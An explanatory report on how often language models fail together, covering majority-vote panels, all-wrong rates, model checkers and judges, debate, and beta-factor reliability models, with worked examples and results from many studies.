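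The other models' choice was better on all seven benchmarks, though the difference on GPQA was not statistically significant. The 20-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to six problems, 17 correct against 11. The gain on AIME 2025 is two problems, and a later comparison in the paper lists the same panel at 33.3%, which would mean no gain. The 7-point gain on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, is based on far more data.

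Part of the gain may come from consulting stronger models, not just different ones. When DeepSeek-V3.2 made all 12 attempts on AIME 2024, a vote among its answers scored 63.3%, compared with 36.7% for Qwen. To separate the two effects, Liu compared panels of two to four different models with equally large panels made of repeated runs of one model, averaged over the same four models. The mixed panels had a large advantage only on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. They were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate there, while on AIME 2025 and GPQA the difference ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

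Liu also let panels answer directly. Four models with one attempt each solved 70.0% of the AIME 2024 problems, while Qwen solved 43.3% with 32 attempts. Average accuracy rose from 41% for panels of two to 73% for panels of six. But the choice of members mattered as much as their number. Removing Claude or Kimi from the panel of four reduced its score to 50%, while removing Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77%.

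### How often was the whole panel wrong together?

The four models in Liu's panel never all gave the same wrong answer on AIME, but they did on 0.4% of MATH-500, 3.0% of GPQA and 4.0% of OlympiadBench. Liu describes this rate as near zero in mathematics and higher in science, but the OlympiadBench result shows that a whole panel can also give the same wrong answer to hard mathematics problems.

These rates are shares of all problems, and they look small on GPQA partly because the models were unanimous on only 26 of the 198 questions. The grader marked six of those 26 answers wrong. On MATH-500, the models were unanimous on 85% of the problems and right on 99.5% of those.

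The 14% rate of shared errors on MMLU-Pro is probably too high, because Liu's grading program seems to have marked many right answers wrong. Liu's panel scored only 46% on the benchmark, although it included Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Chen found to be 85% accurate on a sample of 200 of its questions. If several models gave the same right answer and the program marked it wrong, that would count as a shared error. This happened on GPQA, where two of the six shared errors were really correct answers.

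### Why did Kohli and Liu reach different conclusions?

Lower correlation doesn't explain Liu's better results, because the errors of Liu's four models were more correlated than those of Kohli's nine judges, with an average correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of votes, Liu's panel was worth only 1.7 independent votes.

Kohli compared a panel with its best member, while Liu compared a panel with repeated runs of one model. Kohli's panel scored 72.0% on MNLI, 4.5 points above its judges' average accuracy of 67.5%. Liu acknowledges that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the members differ greatly in strength. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, Liu's panel scored 90.9% and its best member scored 93.3%.

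The tasks also differed in how many wrong answers were possible. Suppose that four of nine models are right. On a yes-or-no question, the other five outvote them. On an AIME problem, the other five might give five different numbers, and then the right answer wins with four votes. Kohli's items had at most two wrong labels, so wrong votes usually went to the same label. The effective number of votes doesn't account for this difference between tasks.

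Finally, some of Kohli's items had two defensible answers, whereas a mathematics problem has one right answer. Adding judges can't settle a question whose reference label was chosen by a narrow margin.

### The ceiling on any choice among members' answers

Chen set an upper limit on what any method of combining models can achieve if it returns one of their answers. Voting is one such method. Others are routing, which sends each question to the model that seems best suited to it, and cascades, which consult a stronger model when a cheap one seems unsure. When every member is wrong, all of these methods must be wrong too. Their accuracy therefore cannot exceed one minus the all-wrong rate, and the most they can gain over the best member is

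largest possible gain = best member's error rate − all-wrong rate

The limit does not apply to a system that writes a new answer of its own after reading the members' answers.

Reaching the ceiling would require knowing which member to trust on each question. The majority vote in the Colombian law study fell 14 points short of its ceiling. Chen tested ways of choosing a member for each question, using 15 models on a mixture of fairly easy benchmarks. Choosing a correct model whenever there was one would have gained 4.4 points over the best model. A router trained to choose a model based on the question's text gained about half a point, and three more elaborate routers gained nothing.

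Pairwise correlations do not determine the all-wrong rate. A small example, equivalent to the one in Chen's proof, shows why. Two pools each contain three models, A, B and C, that answer the same four questions.

| Question | Models wrong in pool 1 | Models wrong in pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both pools, every model is wrong on two of the four questions, and every pair is wrong together on exactly one. Independent errors would overlap at the same rate (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), so every pairwise error correlation is 0. But the all-wrong rate is 0 in pool 1 and 25% in pool 2. Because the two pools have identical error rates and pairwise correlations, no calculation from those figures could distinguish them.

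The example also shows that a higher ceiling doesn't guarantee a more accurate majority vote. Pool 1 has a ceiling of 100%, but its majority is right only on question 1. Pool 2's majority is right on 75% of the questions, equal to its ceiling.

### Sixty-seven models on mathematics

Chen then measured the all-wrong rate for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the 330 MATH-500 problems that every model had answered, all 67 were wrong on 17, or 5.2%. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

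Chen compared the observed rate at which all 67 models were wrong with a rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. The prediction assumes that each model has a hidden score on each problem, partly shared with the other models and partly its own, and errs if that score falls below a threshold. With an average correlation of 0.78 between hidden scores, the predicted rate is 2.1%. The observed rate was about 2.5 times as high, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. The ratio of observed to predicted rates grew with the size of the pool, from 1 for pairs to about 2.5 for all 67 models.

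The calculation uses the correlation of hidden scores, which is different from the error correlation used elsewhere in this report (0.53 for these models). Entering 0.53 instead gives a prediction of 0.16% and makes the excess look like a factor of 32. Chen made this error in an earlier version of the analysis and corrected it.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) uses the same kind of hidden-score model to show that adding members does not reduce a majority vote's error rate to zero. If each model misses 20% of yes-or-no questions and the hidden scores have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited panel is wrong about 12% of the time. The all-wrong rate does fall to zero in this hidden-score model, because every member has some chance of answering each question correctly. Chen attributes the excess to problems on which no model has any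 chance. If 3% of problems are like that, the all-wrong rate cannot fall below 3%, however many models join the pool.

A faulty answer key or grading program would have the same effect, and there is some reason to suspect one. The best of Chen's 67 models solved only 83.6% of the MATH-500 problems, while Liu's vote among 12 attempts by Qwen3-235B solved 95.2%. Qwen solved all but seven of the full 500 problems in at least one of those attempts, so it solved at least 10 of the 17 that all 67 models supposedly missed. Chen's pool included a version of the same model. Limits on answer length could also have contributed.

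This objection applies less to a smaller experiment on programming, because Chen kept only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution. All 18 models failed on five of 63 hard problems (7.9%), about three times the predicted rate, though the interval for that ratio is wide, from 1.5 to 6.2.

### The same questions with and without options

The share of questions that every model gets wrong can depend greatly on the form of the question. Chen gave 52 models 130 GPQA questions with four options each, and for every question at least one model was right. Chen then removed the options and asked 18 models to write their own answers. All 18 were wrong on ten (12.7%) of the 79 questions with complete results.

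Models can get multiple-choice questions right by guessing. If 18 models guessed at random among four options, all of them would miss a question only 0.6% of the time, and for 52 models the chance is less than one in a million. An all-wrong rate of zero therefore doesn't show that at least one model knows the answer to each question, or that a system could identify that model. Models drawn to the same wrong answer can still all fail, as all 15 did on five four-option questions in the Colombian law study.

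Multiple-choice options can also help a model recognise an answer it wouldn't have produced. In *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), a study of medical exam questions, removing the options reduced models' average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%.

The all-wrong rate of 12.7% depends on how the answers were graded. Five language models judged whether each written answer matched the reference, and the majority verdict counted. The rate would have been 3.8% if one favourable verdict had been enough, and 24.1% if all five had been required. It was above zero under every rule, but its size is uncertain.

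### When does a panel beat its best member?

A majority of three overrules its best member only when the other two agree on a different answer. The panel therefore beats its best member if, in those cases, the other two are right more often than the best member is. (This assumes that the best member decides when all three give different answers.)

Suppose the two weaker models are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent of the best member's. The table shows how accurate the best member can be before their votes make the panel less accurate than that member alone.

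| Relation between the weaker models' errors | The vote helps if the best member's accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| Independent | 94% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 86% |
| One copies the other | 80% |

These limits equal the probabilities we calculated earlier that two such models are right when they agree. In the last row the vote can never help, because the best member is at least as accurate as the others. If the questions had ten options with equally tempting wrong answers, the limit at a correlation of 0.5 would rise from 86% to 98%, because the weaker models would rarely agree on a wrong answer.

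Real panels often combine models of very different strength. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On average, a group's majority vote was 10 points less accurate than its best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points less accurate on the easier mixture. When Chen used only models of similar accuracy, groups of three different models beat three runs of the best one by an average of 2.7 points. The gain on MATH-500 was 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant.

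Recent models show the same pattern. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 3,076 medical questions. The vote of all 12 was right on 88.0% of the questions, and the best single model on 88.3%. The best committee of four, which they picked after seeing the results, reached 89.4%.

A panel's best member keeps most of its lead over the vote even without the unfair advantage of being chosen with hindsight. Tieman and Markou chose the best member of each panel on half of the questions and scored it on the other half. Across ten benchmarks, the average member was right on 65.5% of questions, the panel's most common answer on 78.1%, and the best member on 84.7%. Graded questions from the task were therefore enough to find a model that beat the vote by more than six points. Without such questions, the vote is the safer choice, since it was almost 13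 points better than the average member. When they are available, a vote is worth its extra cost mainly if the leading models are about equally accurate and seldom give the same wrong answers.

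## Does a second model catch the first model's errors?

A second model usually catches some of the first model's errors, but often fewer than its general accuracy would lead you to expect. It helps most on tasks where an answer is easier to check than to find, and least when the first model is strong.

### The errors that get through

In a common arrangement, one model answers each item and another, the checker, accepts or rejects the answer. The errors that remain are those the first model makes and the checker accepts. How often the checker accepts the first model's mistakes therefore matters more than the checker's average accuracy.

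Suppose the first model errs on 10% of items, and the checker misses 20% of errors in a general test that includes many models' mistakes. If the checker also missed 20% of the first model's errors, wrong answers would get through on 2% of items. But if the two models share weaknesses and the checker misses 60% of the first model's errors, wrong answers would get through on 6% of items. The table also assumes that the checker accepts 95% of right answers.

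| | Checker misses 20% of the errors | Checker misses 60% of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Items with a wrong answer accepted | 2% | 6% |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Checker's overall accuracy | 93.5% | 89.5% |

Three times as many errors get through in the second case, but the checker's overall accuracy falls by only four points because most of the answers it sees are right. Overall accuracy can also make a useful checker look useless. The checker in the last column removes 40% of the errors, yet its accuracy is slightly lower than the 90% that accepting every answer would give.

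Some checkers answer the item themselves and accept the first model's answer if the two match. If component B from the 100-item example checked A this way, it would accept 9 of A's 20 wrong answers, or 45%. If their errors were independent and each item had four options, with the wrong ones equally tempting, B would accept only about 7%.

### When two models accept the same false claim

Gorbett and colleagues studied a simpler case, in which two models separately judge the same fixed claims. They used their formula for joint errors to measure how much false agreement (both models accepting the same false claim) comes from the models' error rates and how much from correlation.

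The tests covered 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets. After a correction for the models' tendency to accept claims too readily, 13.3% false agreement remained. Most of that, 9.3 percentage points, would have occurred even if the errors were uncorrelated, because it is the product of the models' error rates. Correlation accounted for the other 4.0 points.

This is why pairing models from different families helped so little. It lowered the error correlation for both types of classifier that read the models' internal activity, but barely changed false agreement.

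| Classifier | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|
| First type | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Second type | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two came from different families. On average, disagreement between the two classifiers exposed only about 40% of the more accurate one's errors.

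### What can contradictions reveal?

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect part of it without that knowledge. They asked models about pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." A model that accepts both claims is wrong about one of them, even if we don't know which. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error.

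Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim, so the test finds the shared error. In the other four, both models reject the true claim. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared *flip*, and the test misses it because each model's two verdicts are consistent, even though both are wrong. The test therefore shows that false agreement is at least 6%, when it is really 10%.

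No test based only on the verdicts could find the flips without further assumptions, because the same verdicts from both models would be correct if the other claim in the pair were the true one. The test also misses a shared error if only one of the two models contradicts itself, because the other model's consistent answer could be right.

At the models' usual thresholds, the test found 71% to 98% of the false agreement, depending on the dataset. These rates were high partly because models that accept claims too readily often accept both claims in a pair. With that bias removed, the test found 30% to 78%. It would find no errors in a model that never contradicted itself, even though such a model could make many.

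Gorbett and colleagues also calculated how often a claim that both models accepted was false. On three datasets, the typical figure for a pair of models was between 8% and 37%, of which the test could establish 2% to 11% without an answer key. On a fourth dataset, of simple factual statements, it was below 3%. Half of the claims in these tests were false, a much higher share than a good answering model would produce. If only a tenth were false, the same acceptance rates would reduce the 37% to roughly 5%. However, the models judged fixed claims instead of each other's answers, and errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's answer.

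### Judges that give credit for shared mistakes

Developers also use models as judges of other models. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company on the HELM leaderboard and used its answers as the answer key for all the others. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and to underrate more accurate ones.

The table shows how this happens with a judge that is right on 80 of 100 items, assuming the judge and the model it grades give the same wrong answer on 75% of the items both miss.

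| Model's true score | Both right | Same wrong answer | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 56 | 12 | 68 |
| 80 | 72 | 9 | 81 |
| 95 | 79 | 3 | 82 |

The judge accepts wrong answers when it makes the same mistakes, and it rejects right answers when it would get the question wrong itself. The best model is 15 points more accurate than the middle one, but the judge scores it only one point higher. If errors were independent and each item had four equally plausible options, the judge would give the weakest model only 51, so its overrating of that model is a sign of shared mistakes.

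In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, nine judges graded 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, deciding from their own knowledge whether each answer was right. The researchers used CAPA to measure how similar each judge was to each model on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. After the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

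For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%. If their free-text answers were no more accurate, the judge accepted at least half of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and at least a third of Llama's.

Goel and colleagues call this *affinity bias*, after the tendency of human interviewers to favour candidates like themselves. But a judge that accepts the wrong answers it would have given itself, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, will produce the same result even if it doesn't favour familiar answers.

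### Strong models make errors that are harder to catch

The share of errors a checker catches also depends on which model made them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers to more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Checkers rejected a much smaller share of the wrong answers from stronger models. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models share a developer, which may explain part of that difference, but nearly every checker showed the same pattern.

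Weak models often contradict themselves or make other visible slips. Strong models tend to make their mistakes early, for example by overlooking a case, and the rest of the solution follows logically from the mistake. When Zhou and colleagues had another model look for visible slips, it found fewer in stronger models' answers.

Suppose the weak model gets 40% of problems wrong and the strong one 10%. With the rejection rates for Qwen2.5-72B, checking cuts the weak model's uncaught errors from 40% to 13% of problems, but the strong model's only from 10% to 8%. The gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 5, although the checker has to reject far more of the weak model's answers. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar narrowing when GPT-4o checked two of Google's Gemma 2 models on fairly easy mathematics problems. The larger model's lead fell from 10.3 points to 2.5.

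A better checker does not necessarily help much. On answers from strong models, GPT-4o improved results only slightly more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither improved them much. Checkers also reject right answers, especially on hard problems, because they often work out their own solution first and get it wrong. Among the hard problems, 39% of wrongful rejections involved such a mistake. These models are no longer the strongest available, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

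### Checking one's own work or another model's

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They compared how models checked their own answers, answers from related models and answers from other model families. They measured *verifier gain*, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the answering model's accuracy. In the first example, the gain is 7.7 points if the checker misses 20% of the errors and 3.4 points if it misses 60%.

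Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from models in other families. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Self-checking gave almost no gain for the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which were trained to reason at length. The Qwen3 models had already questioned their own work while answering in 96% of outputs and the DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Lu and colleagues suggest that this left little for a second check to find.

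The advantage of checking across families may be smaller than it looks. When a strong model checks answers from other families, many of them come from weaker models, which make more errors and, according to Zhou and colleagues, more obvious ones. When it checks its own answers, every error comes from a strong model. A fairer test would compare self-checking with checks by an equally capable model from another family on the same answers.

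Verifier gain can also overstate the improvement in a pipeline that requests new answers until the checker accepts one. Suppose a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, and the checker accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones. Two thirds of the first answers it accepts are right, which implies a gain of 17 points. But on the unsolvable problems, the model produces wrong answers until one passes, so the pipeline's accuracy stays at 50%. In Lu and colleagues' experiments with up to ten attempts, verifier gain still predicted well which pairs would improve most.

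Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had models choose between their own answer and another model's. Models that were better at solving problems were also better judges, and most of their preference for their own answers was justified. But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong on a MATH-500 problem and the other model was right, it chose its own answer 86% of the time. Reasoning at length before the verdict reduced this tendency.

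In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this apparent self-preference by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often still chose the wrong answer, which accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. About half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, so some real bias exists, but most of the effect arises because judges are unreliable on questions they can't answer themselves, whoever wrote the answers. A second model therefore helps most if it can solve the items that the first gets wrong.

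How well a model catches errors in an answer also depends on where the answer appears in the conversation. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in a model's own answer or in a user's message. On average, the 14 models tested were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that models were worse at telling correct code repairs from incorrect ones when they rated their own work in the same conversation instead of a new one.

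But a fresh conversation can't supply missing knowledge. Many of the errors Tsui inserted were easy for the models to correct, such as a wrong answer to 1 + 1. When Tsui instead took errors the models had made naturally and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

### One review by each model, or two by the same one?

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested the choice a developer faces with a budget for two reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. Claude reviewed the work in fresh conversations, and GPT-5.4 reviewed it separately.

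| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice | 43% |
| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 52% |

The mixed pair found significantly more errors than two reviews by Claude. Its lead over two reviews by GPT-5.4 was not statistically significant, so the gain may come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from the difference between the models. Reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, were no better than Claude's own.

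Claude and GPT-5.4 also missed many of the same errors. In the mixed pair's reviews, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 errors, but both missed 65. The correlation between their misses was 0.31, low enough that GPT-5.4 still found 29 errors Claude had missed.

The study is small, and Song could not check Claude's reviews against raw output. Other pairings of the same reviews gave lower totals, as low as 45% for mixed pairs and 30% for two reviews by Claude. A program matched the reviewers' comments to errors described in Korean. Because many of Claude's comments were in English, the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than the ones a model makes naturally.

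### When is checking easier than answering?

Lu and colleagues found that checking brought larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than on science and general knowledge questions. A completed Sudoku takes seconds to check, because each row, column and box must contain every digit once, but solving it can take much longer. Checking a factual answer usually requires the same knowledge as giving one, and a model that lacks that knowledge cannot make up for it by working through the steps.

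However, recognising a fact can be easier than recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained models on invented facts and found that the models learned to verify a fact before they could state it. Checking has an advantage only at intermediate levels of exposure, because models with too little exposure could do neither and models with enough could usually do both.

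The same pattern appeared in GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models with real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When asked to check a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Davidson and colleagues imagine two people who disagree about a score asking the model to check both versions. They report that it would accept the right score and reject the wrong one 70% of the time. That figure is 0.80 × 0.88, which is the correct calculation only if the two verdicts are independent. Depending on how the verdicts are related, the true figure could be anywhere from 68% to 80%.

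These rates also depend on how plausible the wrong answers are. In a test on weekly music charts, the models were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held the same position in a nearby week than if it was another song from the top ten. After training on a changed version of an invented fact, models gave the new answer but often still accepted the old one. In a pipeline, the checker sees wrong answers that another model produced, which are likely to be more plausible than random ones, so tests with random wrong answers may overestimate how many it will catch.

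A second model can still catch most of the first one's errors when both are accurate on the subject. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each more than 90% accurate on stock market closing prices, and they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as expected by chance. If each failed on 8% of questions and they failed together at exactly twice the chance rate, both would fail on 1.3% of questions. Each would then be right on 84% of the questions the other got wrong, compared with 92% if their errors were independent.

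## How can shared failure be reduced or allowed for?

Designers can reduce shared failures by removing a common cause, for example by discarding malformed replies or showing later stages the original problem. Making models debate or mixing different models changes how much they disagree, but often barely reduces their shared error. For the causes that remain, designers can measure how often components fail together and use that rate instead of multiplying the components' individual failure rates.

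### Debate, mixing and temperature

After the models in the Fermi study had answered separately, Fortuna and Bertalanič let the members of each team read one another's answers and revise their own twice. In teams of five copies of one model, this reduced the spread of answers by 93%, but the shared part of the error, measured as a variance, fell by a median of only 0.9%. In the earlier example of three estimates that were all about 100 times too high, a debate like this might bring the estimates closer together while leaving them about as far from the true value.

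One copy had an average error of 2.28 powers of ten, five copies combined had 2.25, and five copies after the debate had 2.23. Combining and debate together reduced the error by 2.1% and used fifteen times as much computation. In a second experiment, copies that revised their answers without seeing the others' improved at least as much, so the small gain seems to come from revising, while reading other answers seems mainly to produce agreement. A pipeline that uses agreement to measure confidence would report much higher confidence after a debate, even though its answers were barely more accurate.

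Mixing models helped more. A team of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average for teams of copies of each model. But it was not clearly better than a team of copies of its best member, and none of the 4,928 possible mixtures of two to five models beat a team of copies of the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. Among mixtures of five, the team's error depended almost entirely on how accurate its members were (correlation 0.98) and hardly at all on how correlated their errors were (−0.10).

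Raising the temperature hardly helped, because the shared error fell slightly while the scatter within teams rose by a similar amount. Giving each model a different template for breaking down the question reduced the error by 4.6%, but the reduction was not statistically significant after correction for testing six variations.

### The same wrong diagnosis, with and without documents

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 200 written radiology questions with four or five options each. They also formed four panels of three models each. On average, all three members of a panel chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions without documents, and on 6.5% when they received text from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. That difference is about one question per panel, too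 small to show that the documents increased shared errors, but they clearly didn't eliminate them. On average, the panels were no more accurate than their best members.

The table shows the results for a panel of Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1.

| Information given to the models | Vote is right | All three choose the same wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 85.5% | 7.0% |
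| Question and retrieved text | 87.0% | 9.0% |
| Question and a clinician's explanation, with one distracting sentence | 95.0% | 2.0% |

Every model received the same retrieved text for a given question, so a missing or misleading passage could affect the whole panel. With the retrieved text, the vote was wrong less often, but more than two thirds of the remaining errors were unanimous. If a hospital sent only split votes to a human reviewer, 9% of the answers would still be wrong even if the reviewer never made a mistake, because the unanimous errors would never reach them. To detect such errors, the reviewer would also need to see a random sample of unanimous answers.

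The clinicians' explanations helped much more than retrieval. Without the distracting sentence, the explanations raised the 34 models' average accuracy from 73.5% to 94.1%, while the retrieved text raised it to 76.0%. However, the clinicians knew the right answers and wrote the explanations to support them, so the result is an upper limit on what good evidence can do. It doesn't show how well a clinician would correct a model without knowing the answer.

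### Checks whose errors have another source

Instead of asking another model, a pipeline can run the code, check a formal proof, take a measurement or ask a person who has separate information. None of the studies described so far measured how strongly the errors of such checks correlate with a model's, so the main reason to expect different errors is how the checks work. A proof checker applies fixed rules to every step, and a thermometer's reading doesn't depend on what is common in training text, so a mistake that many models share is no more likely to pass either check than an unusual one.

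However, someone has to turn the task into something the check can test. If the model does this, it can carry its own misreading of the task into the check.

| Check | What it can catch | How it can share the model's misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Running code on tests | Crashes and wrong outputs | The model writes the tests from its own reading of the request |
| Formal proof | Invalid steps | The formal statement differs from the original question |
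| Measurement | Wrong values | The model chooses the wrong quantity to measure |
| Person with separate information | Missing or outdated facts | The person sees only the model's summary of the task |

Suppose a model's programs are wrong on 10% of tasks, 7% because of slips in the code and 3% because the model misread the request. Tests catch 95% of the slips. If the model writes the tests from the same misreading, wrong programs pass on 0.35% + 3%, or about 3.4%, of tasks. If a person reads the request independently and writes tests that also catch 80% of the misreadings, wrong programs pass on about 1% of tasks.

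Running code can help. In the scientific imaging tests, error messages and visibly poor images often led agents to fix faulty plans or modules. But an exact tool can correct only the part of the work it does. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had models list the factors in a Fermi estimate and a program multiply them, the teams' average error rose by 0.54 powers of ten, and the share of answers that were more than 100 times too high or too low rose from 51.5% to 66.9%.

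To estimate how much coffee people drink at a conference, for example, a model might multiply 2,000 people by 3 days, 3 cups a day and a quarter of a litre per cup, which gives 4,500 litres. If it also includes the number of talks, the program will multiply by that too, and the answer will be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. The researchers blame the choice of factors, and note that multiplying several wrong factors can give a result further off than a single wrong guess. Adding a list of reference values made the results even worse.

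Programs can also act as judges. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) started with a panel of language models that rated answers to questions, then added programs that used fixed rules to score the same answers for qualities such as structure and readability. They kept adding whichever program most reduced the error on labelled examples, and the best panel included eight of the 30 programs. This suggests that the programs contributed something the models lacked. But GPT-4o wrote the rules, so the programs' scores could still reflect the way it judges answers, and choosing the eight programs required human ratings.

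### Reserving a fraction for shared causes

Reliability engineers have long had to allow for causes that disable several backups at once, such as a maintenance mistake repeated on every pump. The simplest method is the *beta-factor model*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes in *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025). It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that defeats the whole group. The rest occur independently:

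failure rate = β × failure rate + (1 − β) × failure rate

If three components each fail on 10% of items and β is 30%, the shared cause makes all three fail on 3% of items. Their other failures coincide on less than 0.04% of items, so the total stays at about 3%. If the components failed independently, it would be 0.1% (0.1³).

The table compares this with Liu's model, in which components fail together because some items are harder than others. Both dependent models have the same individual failure rate and a pairwise error correlation of 0.28.

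| Components | All fail, independent | All fail, beta-factor model | All fail, varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.0% | 0.6% |

The beta-factor model sets a floor on the probability that all components fail together, and adding components can't lower it. This would fit a question that depends on a document no language model has received. If language models just find some questions harder than others, the floor makes a large panel look less reliable than it is. A designer who knows only the pairwise correlation can't tell which explanation is right, since both fit it exactly.

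The beta-factor model also assumes that a shared cause makes every component fail, never just two out of three. According to the NRC, US nuclear operators have mostly replaced it with a more general version that allows for partial failures, but it can still be useful when data are scarce. In its own plant models, the NRC uses counts of past failures to estimate what share involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on.

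### The beta factor applied to language models

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, applied the beta-factor model to three language models that vote. They also allowed for failures in the program that counts the votes. If that program fails with probability v, then:

P(system fails) = v + (1 − v) × P(at least two models fail)

In the example above, at least two of the three components fail on 4.4% of items. If the voting program fails 1% of the time, the system fails on 5.4% of items. Adding more models can't reduce the system's failure rate below the voting program's own failure rate.

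The study tested a pipeline that reads web pages and lists the official hazard statements for a chemical. Three models each read saved pages for nine substances ten times. On the seven substances with more than one hazard statement, GPT-5-mini made no mistakes, Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 10% of its runs wrong, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B got about 43% wrong. A vote among the three models was much more reliable than the weakest model but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. The vote failed only once, when one model's call was lost and the voting program required the other two to agree.

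Tunctürk and colleagues tried values of the shared fraction from 0 to 1 rather than measuring it. Even a value of 1 raised their upper estimate of the vote's failure rate only from 6.1% to 7.1%. The effect was small partly because they defined the fraction as a share of the best model's failures, and that model, GPT-5-mini, hardly ever failed. This version of the beta-factor model leaves out causes that make only the two weaker language models fail, even though two failures are enough to lose the vote.

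The experiment also could not show whether the two weaker models, Gemini and Qwen, failed together. If their failures were independent, both would be expected to fail in about three runs, but this never happened. However, all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others. If the substances on which each model failed were unrelated, there would still be no overlap 57% of the time. Ten runs on one substance provide little more evidence about shared failure than a single run does, so the number of different items matters most.

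### Voting rules that allow for dependence

A voting rule can give less weight to judges that seem to repeat one another, but Kohli's attempts to do this helped on some tasks and did harm on others. Zhao and colleagues developed a more elaborate method, called CARE. It treats each judge's score as a mixture of the answer's true quality and other influences, such as its length, that can affect many judges at once. The main version for numerical scores works as follows:

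1. Calculate how each judge's scores vary with those of every other judge.
2. Separate direct links between particular judges from hidden factors that influence many judges.
3. Take the strongest hidden factor to be quality, and treat the others as sources of shared error.
4. Weight the judges by how strongly their scores reflect the quality factor.

CARE doesn't need correct answers, but it works only if quality is the strongest influence the judges share. If they all respond more strongly to length, CARE can measure length instead of quality. When that is a risk, the CARE paper suggests using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor.

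The tests of CARE used 11 to 20 judges with up to 14 billion parameters each. On six sets of numerical ratings, CARE had a smaller error than each of the four other methods tested. The largest reduction was 26.8%, relative to a majority vote. On the same data, averaging the scores achieved most of that reduction, and CARE's error was only 9% lower than with averaging. A second version, for yes-or-no judgments and preferences, beat a majority vote on all six datasets tested. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) also models dependence between judges without using correct answers.

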